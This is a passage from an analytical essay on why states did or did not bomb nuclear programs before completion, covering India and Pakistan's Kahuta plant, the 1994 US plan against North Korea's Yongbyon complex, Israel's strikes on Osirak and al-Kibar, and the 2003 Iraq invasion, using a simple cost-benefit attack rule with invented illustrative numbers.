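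The story with the weakest support is that Israel and India planned to bomb Kahuta together. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, summarized a book's claim that Israel offered to carry out the raid from an Indian air base and that Gandhi approved it in March 1984. In this account, India and Israel backed down after the CIA tipped off Zia and the State Department warned India. Shultz had mentioned the danger of an Israeli attack in 1982, so Washington did not consider the idea absurd. But Burr's account of the American documents from 1984 and 1985 mentions no Israeli part in a strike. India probably studied an attack in the early 1980s, but there is no good evidence that Gandhi approved one.

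### Why India held back

An attack on Kahuta would have exposed India's own reactors to retaliation. According to the book that Dawn summarized, the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission warned in Vienna in autumn 1983 that Pakistan would answer a raid on Kahuta by attacking Trombay, India's main nuclear research center. This claim is better supported than the story of the Israeli raid, because the CIA, in its July 1984 report, also expected Pakistan to strike Indian nuclear facilities. The exchange would have favored Pakistan, because Trombay is on the edge of Bombay and a reactor that has been running contains far more dangerous radioactive material than a centrifuge plant. State Department analysts listed the spread of radiation among the reasons India would hold back.

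The CIA also thought that such an exchange would probably lead to full-scale war. India would have been stronger, but it would have been starting a major war to stop a weapon Pakistan did not yet have.

India also had to consider China, since the estimate of September 1981 raised the possibility that China would intervene for Pakistan. China had a direct interest in the program as well. The National Security Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) describes how Pakistan helped China with uranium enrichment and received uranium hexafluoride in return. In 1982, American intelligence also saw signs that China was helping with weapon design. Deng had told Brown that China opposed the Pakistani program, so both China and the United States were supporting Pakistan while saying that they did not want it to have the bomb.

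Indian officials had reason to doubt that a strike would work. One of their notes, quoted by Neo Network, reported that French-designed Crotale missiles protected Kahuta and that the plant formed a "protected centrifuge triangle" with two other sites. A raid on one site might therefore have left part of the program intact. Pakistan had also learned to make some of the electrical equipment its centrifuges needed, which would have helped it rebuild.

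It is harder to tell how much American warnings mattered. The talking points of September 1984 included an offer to "discourage or help deter" an Indian attack, but only as Pakistan moved toward accepting safeguards. Burr says it is unknown whether anyone made the offer to Zia. In November, a Pakistani official told visiting senators that the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, had mentioned a nuclear umbrella, and Hinton denied it on the spot. Apart from the book's account, there is little evidence of a firm American warning to India.

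### Which reason would have been enough?

The closest thing to a test of whether Pakistan was safe without American support came from April to December 1979, when Washington had cut off aid and Desai was making threats. India did not attack, but the bomb was still several years away, and in Bas and Coe's model a rival tolerates a program at that stage anyway. By the time Kahuta could produce enough material for a weapon, American support had returned.

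American displeasure alone would probably not have stopped India, which fought and won the 1971 war even though the United States sided with Pakistan. Doubts about success would not have been enough either, if Indian commanders shared the CIA's view of what their air force could do. The effect of China's support is hard to judge because the estimates describe Chinese intervention only as a possibility.

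The prospect of war with Pakistan, including attacks on Indian reactors, is the reason most likely to have been enough by itself to keep India from attacking, and it did not depend on anyone else's promise. India also had a less dangerous alternative, which the September 1981 estimate discussed. It had already tested a device and could build its own arsenal in response. This option reduced L in the attack rule from the first section, the loss India would suffer if Pakistan got the bomb, so a smaller C was enough to prevent an attack.

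Even this reason was not entirely separate from American protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike was worth 50 to India, and that the expected harm was 40 from war with Pakistan, 10 from Chinese hostility, 10 from American anger and 5 from condemnation elsewhere, for a total of 65. Without American anger the total is still 55, so India does not attack. But if American weapons account for 10 of the 40 from war, removing American support altogether lowers the total to 45, and India attacks. The F-16s could help deter India in this way only once Pakistan had them. Before that, the announcement of the sale gave India a reason to strike early.

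Pakistan therefore had shelter in Narang's sense, but not the kind of protector that Debs and Monteiro's strictest claim requires, because the United States made no recorded commitment to retaliate for an Indian attack. Either Pakistan was strong enough to deter India mostly by itself, or a protector can keep a program safe without promising to fight for it.

### How the protection ended

The United States protected Pakistan because it needed Pakistan's help in the Afghan war, even though it opposed the bomb. Zia therefore only had to remain useful until Pakistan had finished building it. No proliferator can plan on such an arrangement. Pakistan was under American sanctions in 1979 and gained protection only because the Soviet Union decided to invade Afghanistan.

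In December 1987 Norman Wulf, the acting head of the arms control agency, warned that the American relationship with Pakistan was unlikely to survive the end of the Afghan war without real nuclear restraint. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, but the United States did not toughen its policy at once. Glenn (1989), in *Nuclear Arms Race in South Asia*, complained to the Senate that Pakistan had broken its 5% pledge, and he put into the record a Washington Post report that the United States had released Pakistan from it. Bush certified Pakistan again that October.

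In October 1990, President Bush had concluded that Pakistan now had a bomb, so he did not give the certification that the Pressler amendment required, and new aid stopped. The administration had asked for $564 million for the coming year, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Because the amendment penalized possessing a bomb and not developing one, its main penalty took effect only after the window of vulnerability had closed.

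## North Korea: retaliation as a shield, 1993 to 2006

North Korea was far weaker than the United States, and it lost its main patron when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. But it kept a huge army near its border with South Korea and thousands of artillery pieces within range of Seoul. In 1994 the Pentagon had a plan to destroy the North's nuclear complex at Yongbyon and expected it to work. American officials set the plan aside because they feared a war in South Korea would follow.

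### How the crisis began

Kim Il Sung, who ruled North Korea until his death in 1994, became interested in nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. According to Brookings (2016), he thought the Soviet Union had given in to the United States during the Cuban missile crisis and decided to rely on his own forces. China rejected North Korea's demand for nuclear technology (Pacific Forum, 2024), but the Soviet Union delivered a research reactor in 1965.

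The crisis of the 1990s was about a later reactor at the same site. In April 1984 the CIA concluded that the reactor would be able to make significant quantities of weapons-grade plutonium, as the former CIA analyst Torrey Froscher recounts in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2019). North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but put off inspections until 1992. It then told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. The inspectors suspected that North Korea had separated more, and American satellite images showed what looked like camouflaged waste sites, where samples might reveal whether it had. When the agency demanded access, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended that decision in June.

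In November 1993 American intelligence agencies reportedly judged that there was a "better than even chance" that North Korea had already built one or two weapons. State Department analysts dissented, and three officials who worked on the crisis later dismissed the estimate as "precision without accuracy". If the estimate was right, an attack could no longer prevent a North Korean bomb and could only keep the arsenal small.

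In the spring of 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor. The spent fuel held enough plutonium for five or six bombs, according to Sigal in *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, or four or five, according to Froscher. The plutonium was still inside the fuel rods, and separating it would take a few months. William Perry, then secretary of defense, and his assistant secretary Ashton Carter later wrote in *The Crisis Last Time* that once North Korea had extracted the plutonium, it could move the material anywhere, which would make it much harder to find and destroy.

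### What the strike was expected to do

Perry ordered a plan to destroy Yongbyon with conventional precision weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war* (2017) mentions cruise missiles and F-117 stealth fighters. In an interview for Frontline's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble*, Ashton Carter said that planners studied each building to work out where a bomb would have to hit to bring it down. The buildings included the fuel fabrication plant, the reprocessing plant and two unfinished reactors.

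The operating reactor was the hardest target because, like the one at Chernobyl, it contained graphite that could burn and spread radioactive material downwind. But the planners were confident they could collapse it and bury the plutonium inside without causing such a fire. Ashton Carter expected the strike to set the program back many years. He and Perry both called the strike "surgical", and neither gave a casualty figure for the strike itself. It would not have reached any plutonium that North Korea had separated earlier, perhaps enough for one or two bombs.

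### What a second Korean war was expected to do

The large casualty figures in accounts of 1994 all refer to the war that might have followed. Ashton Carter told Frontline that officials expected "many, many tens of thousands of deaths" among Americans and Koreans, soldiers and civilians. He wrote in *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (Harvard Magazine, 2003) that a war could cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. The two statements are compatible because casualties include the wounded.

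Other estimates are higher. *The Two Koreas*, a Los Angeles Times review of Don Oberdorfer's book of the same name, gives an estimate of 1 million dead, including more than 100,000 American soldiers, and a cost above $100 billion, about double that of the Persian Gulf War. The Washington Examiner's *History lesson* attributes to Pentagon planners an estimate of up to 1 million casualties, military and civilian, on both sides. Since the wounded usually outnumber the dead, the second estimate implies far fewer deaths. That makes it easier to reconcile with Ashton Carter's figures, though any estimate for so uncertain a war could be several times too high or too low.

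None of these figures isolates the damage from artillery fire on Seoul. That damage would depend on how many guns could reach the city, how long they could fire before American and South Korean forces destroyed them, and how quickly people took shelter. A short bombardment would have killed far fewer people than a general war. Perry told the Los Angeles Times in 2017 that retaliation might begin as a relatively minor conflict but was all too likely to grow. The planners also had to allow for chemical weapons, which North Korea clearly had, according to a passage from a book by Perry and Ashton Carter in The Christian Science Monitor's *Time for a preemptive strike against North Korea*.

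American officials were confident of winning a war. Ashton Carter thought the allies would destroy North Korea's forces within a few weeks and then its government. North Korea's threat to retaliate was therefore strange, because a leader who answered a strike on Yongbyon by attacking the South would be ending his own rule. Carter suggested telling North Korea so in advance, but admitted nobody could assure the president that it would not "irrationally lash out".

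A threat of this kind can deter an attack even if it is probably a bluff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a North Korean arsenal would do 100 units of harm to the United States, that a strike has a 90% chance of preventing it, and that a general war would do 300 units of harm to the United States and its allies. If the risk of war is the strike's only downside, the strike is worthwhile only when the chance of war is below 30% (90 ÷ 300). North Korea can therefore deter the strike by persuading the Americans that there is about a one-in-three chance it would lead to war.

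Ashton Carter thought the risk was worth running in 1994, and still thought so in 2003. Perry agreed that a nuclear North Korea was dangerous enough to justify risking war, but he was unwilling to start one while other options remained. They worked on the same plan with the same intelligence, so their disagreement suggests the decision was close.

### South Korea's fear of war

Most of the damage would have fallen on South Korea. On April 21, 1994, its defense minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry that "[i]f there is another war, the country will be totally wiped out". He thought a new war would be a hundred times worse than the Korean War of 1950–53, according to a cable published by the National Security Archive (2014). Perry replied that the United States would not initiate a war but should not invite one by being weak.

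The cable shows that South Korea feared war but does not record it vetoing a strike. Rhee agreed with Perry that the allies needed to strengthen their deterrent. Still, the United States had about 37,000 troops in South Korea and would have fought any war beside South Korean forces, so it could hardly ignore South Korea's government. Ashton Carter said in 2003 that a strike would not be realistic for the allies in the region until diplomacy had been tried and failed.

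### June 1994 and the Agreed Framework

By June the United States was pursuing United Nations sanctions. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war and threatened to turn Seoul into a "sea of flames". Perry therefore wanted to send more troops first, which would greatly reduce allied casualties if the North invaded.

On June 14, Perry and his commanders went over the plan to strike Yongbyon, according to The Daily Beast. Two days later he briefed President Clinton. Perry told Frontline that he was presenting three options for reinforcing South Korea, although some people remember the meeting as the moment when Clinton nearly ordered the strike. Perry had already put the strike plan "off to the side" but had not rejected it. The immediate danger was that North Korea would attack in response to sanctions or reinforcements.

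During the briefing, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang, where he had met Kim Il Sung. Kim was willing to freeze the program in return for talks and a different type of reactor. Carter then announced the offer on CNN, which made it harder for Clinton to refuse. Kim died in July, but the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on October 21.

North Korea agreed to stop all activity at Yongbyon under continuous IAEA inspection. In return, the United States, South Korea and Japan would build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, and supply heavy fuel oil until the reactors were running. North Korea would dismantle Yongbyon once the reactors reached a certain stage of construction. South Korea expected to pay about $3 billion. Its president, Kim Young Sam, wanted the United States to normalize relations with the North more slowly, so his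 government feared an overly generous deal as well as a war.

The freeze lasted eight years. Ashton Carter estimated in 2003 that without it North Korea could have had enough plutonium for about 50 bombs. The deal delayed the plutonium program for about as long as a successful strike might have, without a war. But it did not provide for regular searches for a hidden enrichment plant or weapons laboratory, and it left North Korea's already separated plutonium in place. The United States also failed to deliver much of the political side of the deal. Perry said that Congress would never have accepted a peace agreement or diplomatic relations, and that the State Department gave up trying.

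After North Korea fired a missile over Japan in 1998, Clinton asked Perry, who had left office, to review American policy. Ashton Carter, who assisted him, recalls an argument they thought they could make to the North Koreans: the North didn't need nuclear weapons for its security because its conventional forces already made war very unattractive to the United States. Debs and Monteiro would expect this to be true of a strong state. But artillery could protect North Korea only as long as its enemies couldn't destroy the guns quickly. North Korean leaders had watched the United States defeat Iraq's large army in 1991, and a bomb would have been useful insurance against losing that protection.

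### Why no strike came between 2002 and 2006

In October 2002, the American envoy James Kelly went to Pyongyang with evidence of a secret program to enrich uranium. According to the Center for American Progress, this episode triggered the collapse of the Agreed Framework. The United States stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted the Yongbyon reactor. It tested its first bomb on October 9, 2006.

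The United States was preparing to invade Iraq when the framework collapsed. Ashton Carter complained in Harvard Magazine that "all eyes" were on Iraq and that the George W. Bush administration still had no North Korea policy in late 2002. Carter was a former Clinton official criticizing his successors, which weakens his complaint a little, but the timing supports it. The invasion began in March 2003, and the occupation tied down a large part of the American army.

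Iraq probably explains the neglect better than it explains why the United States didn't strike. The United States had also held back in 1994, when it had a much better target and no comparable war elsewhere. In 2003 North Korea could still devastate Seoul, but a strike would have achieved less, so in the attack rule from the first section, C was about the same and s had fallen. By March, Ashton Carter was saying that North Korea had moved the fuel rods, so bombing Yongbyon might no longer have buried the plutonium. American planners also couldn't be sure of hitting the enrichment program, because a centrifuge plant could have been almost anywhere.

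After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Americans feared that North Korea might sell plutonium to terrorists, which raised L, the harm they expected from a North Korean bomb. The Bush administration also talked about regime change more openly than Clinton's had. But it faced a South Korean government committed to reconciliation with the North, and it chose to negotiate. American analysts also believed by then that North Korea had one or two nuclear weapons, so an attacker could no longer rule out nuclear retaliation.

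Some Americans still wanted to use force. In July 2006, when North Korea tested several missiles, Ashton Carter had recently co-written an article calling for a pre-emptive strike (NPR, *Analyst*, 2006). Bush did not order a strike.

### Does artillery make a state strong?

Debs and Monteiro expect a state that is weaker than its adversary to be less dangerous to attack. North Korea was much weaker than the United States but very dangerous to attack, because its guns threatened South Korea, a US ally whose capital is close to the border. That threat protected North Korea from an American attack.

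North Korea was strong in the sense that it could make an attacker regret the war. American officials expected to defeat it in weeks, so it was weak if strength means being able to win or hold out. The first definition fits the theory's logic better, because an attacker cares about its losses as well as the final result. Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003, had no comparable way to punish an attack. But defining strength as the ability to punish an attacker also exposes the theory to the charge of circularity, unless someone judged beforehand how much harm the state could do.

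In this case people did judge the danger of a strike beforehand. Rhee's warning dates from April 1994. That May, Cushman's *Military Options in Korea's End Game* (1994) described North Korea as an "economic basket case" with "a massive capability to invade the South". Perry said in a speech the same month that the allies had to take the North's large conventional forces seriously, according to the Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Nuclear Program*. An observer in May 1994 could therefore have predicted that a strike would be very dangerous. It would have been harder to predict that the danger would prevent one, because Ashton Carter was prepared to accept that danger.

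This evidence also weakens the finding by Fuhrmann and Kreps that retaliation does not deter attackers. Perry believed the strike would work, but said he held back because it might start a conventional war. An attacker able to destroy the guns before they did much damage, perhaps with the help of AI, would have less reason to hold back.

### Did China protect North Korea?

China and North Korea signed a treaty in 1961 that obliges each to help the other if attacked. The treaty formally gave North Korea the kind of protector that Debs and Monteiro's strictest claim requires, but China's commitment was doubtful by the 1990s. China was improving relations with South Korea, and Pacific Forum argues that neither ally had much power to make the other meet its demands.

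American officials under President George H. W. Bush acknowledged that they were unsure of China's intentions, but concluded that China was unlikely to do anything that might threaten the North Korean government, according to documents described by the National Security Archive (2017). That did not mean China would fight for North Korea. When Perry and Ashton Carter explained their caution in 1994, they pointed to the danger to South Korea, a danger that would have existed without the treaty.

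China's protection probably mattered more against economic pressure than against military attack. Perry said in 2017 that the United States had never got China to cooperate on a package of incentives and penalties. Narang's looser idea of shelter covers this kind of help, which may have kept the North Korean government in power long enough to finish the bomb. But Debs and Monteiro's emphasis on conventional retaliation explains the 1994 decision not to bomb Yongbyon with better support than Narang's emphasis on China. An observer at the time could have counted the guns around Seoul, but even the American government was guessing about what China would do.

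## Iraq and Syria: programs attacked before completion

Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, each before it had started running. Iraq responded by starting a larger program in secret, while no comparable Syrian program is known. The United States bombed Iraq's nuclear program during the 1991 war, having badly underestimated its size. It invaded Iraq in 2003 over a nuclear program that had already ended.

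### What Osirak could have produced

In the mid-1970s Iraq tried to buy a French gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor. This reactor, which became known as Osirak, used ordinary water and was much worse at making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", according to the political scientist Dan Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005).

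Iraq could have made plutonium by placing natural uranium in or around the reactor's core. Estimates of how much it could have made differ by a factor of 25. Most of the estimates below come from Reiter, and the CIA's come from its assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983). The last column shows how long Iraq would have needed to make 5 kilograms, the minimum for the most sophisticated bomb design.

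| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, using only spare positions in the core | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | about 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| CIA, with uranium placed around the core | up to 10 kg | 6 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 2 to 3 months |

These figures assume that nobody interfered, which is unlikely. French technicians worked at the reactor and filed daily reports, and IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times and use far more fuel than research required. France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as it noticed. The CIA strongly believed that Iraq could not easily have surrounded the core with uranium without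 the French or the inspectors finding out.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, thought Iraq could get around these controls. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for several months after Iranian aircraft bombed the site in 1980, and it could have worked between their visits. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed during those months, and that the extra demand for fuel would have exposed the scheme even if nobody saw it. His answer is convincing for the 1980s but a little weaker after that, because France's right to keep technicians at the reactor ran only until 1989, although Iraq would still have needed French fuel.

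Osirak was therefore poorly suited to making a bomb quickly, but Iraq wanted it for more than research. Braut-Hegghammer argues in her Belfer Center brief that Iraq planned to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later acquired a better reactor free of inspections. Israel correctly judged that Saddam wanted a bomb but overestimated how quickly this reactor could help him build one.

### The raid and the secret program

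Israel first tried to talk France out of the sale and then leaked warnings to the press. In April 1979 saboteurs damaged the reactor's core in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer on the French coast, and someone assassinated three scientists working on the project. Iraq and France carried on. When Prime Minister Menachem Begin put an air strike to his security cabinet in October 1980, his deputy and the head of military intelligence had doubts. Opponents questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb and warned of political damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Begin overruled them. He wanted to attack before the reactor was running, because bombing it later could release radioactive material.

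On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian (Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*). Iraq was fighting Iran and was in no position to start a second war. The United Nations Security Council condemned the attack and said Iraq was entitled to compensation, but imposed no sanctions. In 2009, an Iraqi member of parliament was still trying to collect at least $1 billion from Israel, according to the nuclear research organization NTI (2009). C was therefore small in the attack rule from the first section.

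Three months after the raid, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been imprisoned on suspicion of helping the opposition. He told Jafar that Iraq would need a deterrent against Israel and that the goal was now to build one in secret. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their new plants.

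Reiter writes that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, but does not date the totals. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a smaller, tenfold increase in scientists and money. Saddam may have promised a tenfold increase and later spent more, but the gap suggests both figures are rough.

More money did not bring quick results. Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium at the same time and abandoned one, gaseous diffusion, in 1987. Fields describes progress up to that year as fitful. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000 more, which Jafar expected to be ready by 1993 or 1994. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995, and enough for three more each year by 1997.

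American intelligence missed the change. In June 1983, two years after Saddam gave Jafar his instructions, the CIA wrote that it could see "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq. Its analysts noticed that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy, but they thought Iraq could not make material for a bomb before the 1990s, and then only if a foreign country soon sold it a large reactor. They were still looking mainly for plutonium, as their predecessors had in China and Pakistan.

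### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

Many American officials later credited the raid with keeping nuclear weapons out of Saddam's hands before the 1991 Gulf War. The most careful case for this view is Tamsett's, from 2004. He argued that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was too difficult for it. Iraq might otherwise have put the same money and people into building secret reactors. Tamsett took Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 as evidence that the raid worked.

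Reiter thinks Iraq would not have built a bomb by 1991, even without the raid. Osirak could not have supplied much plutonium before France cut off the fuel, and Iraqi scientists had still not solved several design problems common to plutonium and uranium weapons. He also doubts that Iraq could have built a secret reactor in time. Iraq began work on one in 1985 but dropped it around 1988 with only paper studies done, and the plans relied on parts salvaged from Osirak. Another skeptic is Richard Betts, who wrote *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006) about the raid.

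The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) reports on declassified American documents that support the skeptics. They suggest that the reactor's European builders had contained Iraq's nuclear ambitions before Israel attacked.

The claim that the raid made matters worse needs more evidence than the claim that it achieved little, because it depends on what Saddam would have done if Israel had left Osirak alone. He repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons. In December 1979 he ordered his scientists to build one, according to Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom other Iraqi insiders accused of lying. Another scientist, Imad Khadduri, says the weapons program began only after the raid, but Reiter thinks this is probably an overstatement. Saddam might also have started a secret program without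 the raid once he realized that Osirak was useless for weapons. Reiter replies that the raid probably made him start sooner.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to write a history of the program. She described the Iraqi effort before the raid as "directionless and disorganized". She found that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons program where none had existed, but also pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route.

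If she is right, whether the raid looks like a success depends on the year one considers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the raid Iraq had a 30% chance of starting a serious program in 1981 and would have needed 12 years to finish it, and that the raid made a program certain but added three years to the work. The raid would then have cut the chance of Iraq having a bomb in 1994 from 30% to zero, but raised the chance of it having one in 1997 from 30% to 100%. The real program never produced a bomb, because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990.

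The evidence favors Braut-Hegghammer's account over the claim that the raid kept Iraq from getting a bomb. Saddam's decision to free Jafar so soon after the raid was probably not a coincidence. But enrichment was difficult, so the skeptics go too far if they deny that Iraq lost anything.

### What the 1991 bombing missed

When American aircraft began bombing Iraq in January 1991, their target list contained two nuclear sites, according to the official Gulf War Air Power Survey of 1993. The list grew during the war, but the planners never knew about most of the nuclear program. United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty sites connected with it and described sixteen of them as main facilities.

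The greatest surprise was a very large effort to separate uranium isotopes with electromagnets, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Iraq did some of the research at Tuwaitha, the complex where Osirak had stood, which worried staff who remembered the attack ten years before. Part of the hidden program was therefore at the country's best-known nuclear site, so analysts needed to know what went on inside the buildings as well as where they were.

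The war also showed that the 1981 raid had left dangerous material in Iraq. France had delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for Osirak in 1980, and it remained there under IAEA supervision. The CIA wrote in 1983 that Iraq could no longer divert the reactor's fuel until it rebuilt the reactor. Yet after invading Kuwait, Iraq tried to turn its supervised fuel into a bomb, but the war came before its scientists could finish.

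Inspectors ended the program after bombing had set it back. Iraq had lost the war and was under sanctions, so it had to admit inspectors with the authority to search for equipment and destroy it. This took years, and Iraq concealed what it could. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, concludes in the Arms Control Association article that air power alone will not stop a determined state and that people on the ground have to finish the work.

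Iraq's failure is weaker support for Debs and Monteiro's theory than it first appears. Iraq was weak compared with the United States and had no protector willing to fight for it. Its enemies could have bombed the secret plants in the 1980s if they had known enough about them. Ramberg and Fields both think Iraq might have had a bomb by the middle or later 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. A state in its position could then have got through the window of vulnerability by secrecy alone, which Debs and Monteiro say has never happened. They can fairly reply that Iraq was still several years from a bomb, and that someone might have noticed a plant with 1,000 centrifuges.

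### 2003: proving that a program has ended

The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to search the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. Iraq could not convince its enemies that the program had ended in the twelve years before the invasion.

Iraq's own record was the main obstacle to convincing outsiders that it had given up its weapons programs. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then gave inspectors more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, along with 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fiber for over 1,000 centrifuges. The disclosure was a large step toward honesty, but it also proved that Iraq's earlier declarations had been false. Iraq said that its weapons experts now did other work, but many had stayed together in the same teams, and outsiders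 suspected that they were waiting to resume.

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that Iraq's leaders had no good choice, because both further revelations and further denials made other countries unlikely to lift the sanctions. The leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates, so an order to cooperate did not guarantee cooperation. Saddam later told an American interrogator that he had feared showing Iran how weak Iraq was, which gave him another reason not to be completely open.

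In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Part of their evidence was that Iraq had bought aluminum tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for rockets. Inspectors returned to Iraq that November, and on March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said that the IAEA head was wrong and that the agency had consistently missed what Saddam was doing. The inspectors were right, but the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's program before 1991 had become a reason to distrust them.

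A hypothetical example shows how much this distrust matters. If a rival is 60% confident that a program exists, and thinks each round of inspections has a 50% chance of finding a program if there is one, three rounds that find nothing reduce its confidence to 16%. This is below the 20% that justified attacking a weak state in the earlier example from *Known Unknowns*. If the rival thinks each round has only a one-in-five chance of finding a program, it needs nine such rounds to get below 20%. If it thinks the inspectors would keep missing the program for the same reason, no number of rounds would reduce its confidence enough.

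Iraq didn't have time for nine rounds, and it could do little to deter an attack because its army had never recovered from the 1991 Gulf War. As with North Korea, the fear after September 11, 2001 that terrorists might get a bomb had raised L. With C low and L high, even modest suspicion was enough to prompt an attack. The United States invaded on March 20, 2003, and it soon became clear that Iraq had neither weapons of mass destruction nor active ties to al-Qaeda, as Helfont (2023) writes in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*.

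This explanation assumes that American leaders cared mainly about Iraqi weapons. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that they did, and that they expected an Iraqi bomb to bring a large and rapid shift in power. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a review of twenty years of scholarship, calls this general view the security school. Members of the rival hegemony school think the United States invaded to preserve its dominance and spread liberal democracy. If they are right, the United States might have invaded even with perfect proof that Iraq had disarmed.

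The speed of the invasion gives the hegemony school some support. A government that only wanted to know whether Iraq had a nuclear program could have let the inspectors work for several more months, since Iraq was too weak to exploit the delay. But the Bush administration needed a threat to justify the war to Congress and the public, and a suspected nuclear program was the most frightening one it could cite. Iraq's inability to prove that it had no such program probably made the war possible, even if it was not every official's main reason for wanting to invade.

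### Syria's reactor

In the early 2000s Syria secretly built a reactor with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates. Satellites could photograph the building, but its outer walls gave little sign of the reactor inside. In March 2007 Israeli agents copied photographs from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. The photographs showed a reactor under construction that closely resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. That type was much better suited than Osirak to making plutonium for bombs.

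President George W. Bush refused Olmert's request to bomb the reactor partly because he feared blowback and partly because the intelligence was uncertain. American analysts had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they could not find a plant for separating plutonium or a site for building warheads. In his memoirs, Bush says he told Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies said Syria had a weapons program. This was a stricter standard than he had applied to Iraq, where the agencies had been confident but wrong. That mistake, and the two wars the United States was already fighting, probably made him more cautious.

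Nuclear weapons in the hands of states committed to Israel's destruction were the clearest threat to its existence, Wertman writes in *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (2022). But striking Syria was riskier for Israel than striking Iraq had been in 1981. Syria borders Israel, was not at war with anyone else, and had missiles and chemical weapons. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, lists missile fire and all-out war among the dangers of striking an enemy's nuclear program, particularly when the two countries share a border.

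Israel reduced this danger by keeping quiet. Its aircraft destroyed the reactor shortly after midnight on September 6, and the government refused to say what it had bombed. Israeli officials expected that President Bashar al-Assad would be less likely to retaliate if nobody humiliated him in public. Assad could not complain about losing a reactor without admitting that he had hidden it from inspectors. He said that Israel had hit an unused military building, and his government cleared the ruins and built over them. Israel did not officially admit to the raid until 2018.

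This method lowered C, the harm to the attacker from the strike, without any change in the military balance. Models that treat C as a fixed property of the target do not account for this reduction. The method works only when the target's government can deny that it has lost anything important. Begin could not have used it at Osirak, because the reactor was publicly known.

Syria never built a replacement, as far as anyone knows. Ramberg attributes this to a lack of scientists who could rebuild. North Korea had supplied the design and much of the expertise, and it could hardly do so again with American and Israeli intelligence watching. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made a large nuclear program very difficult in any case. Iraq's secret program escaped notice for about ten years, so the lack of evidence for a Syrian one meant little at first, but it means more now that nearly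 two decades have passed and Assad's government has fallen.

### Does bombing delay a program?

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. The paper concluded that such strikes are more useful than skeptics say but less productive than advocates claim.

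The peacetime result rests on only two strikes since 1941, the raids on Osirak and al-Kibar, according to Fuhrmann and Kreps's summary of their research, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012). If Reiter is right about Osirak, only al-Kibar is left as a clear case of delay. The wartime result also needs care, because a study of what bombing achieved does not count the war's other effects. Bombing destroyed only part of Iraq's program in 1991, but the same war brought in the inspectors who dismantled the rest.

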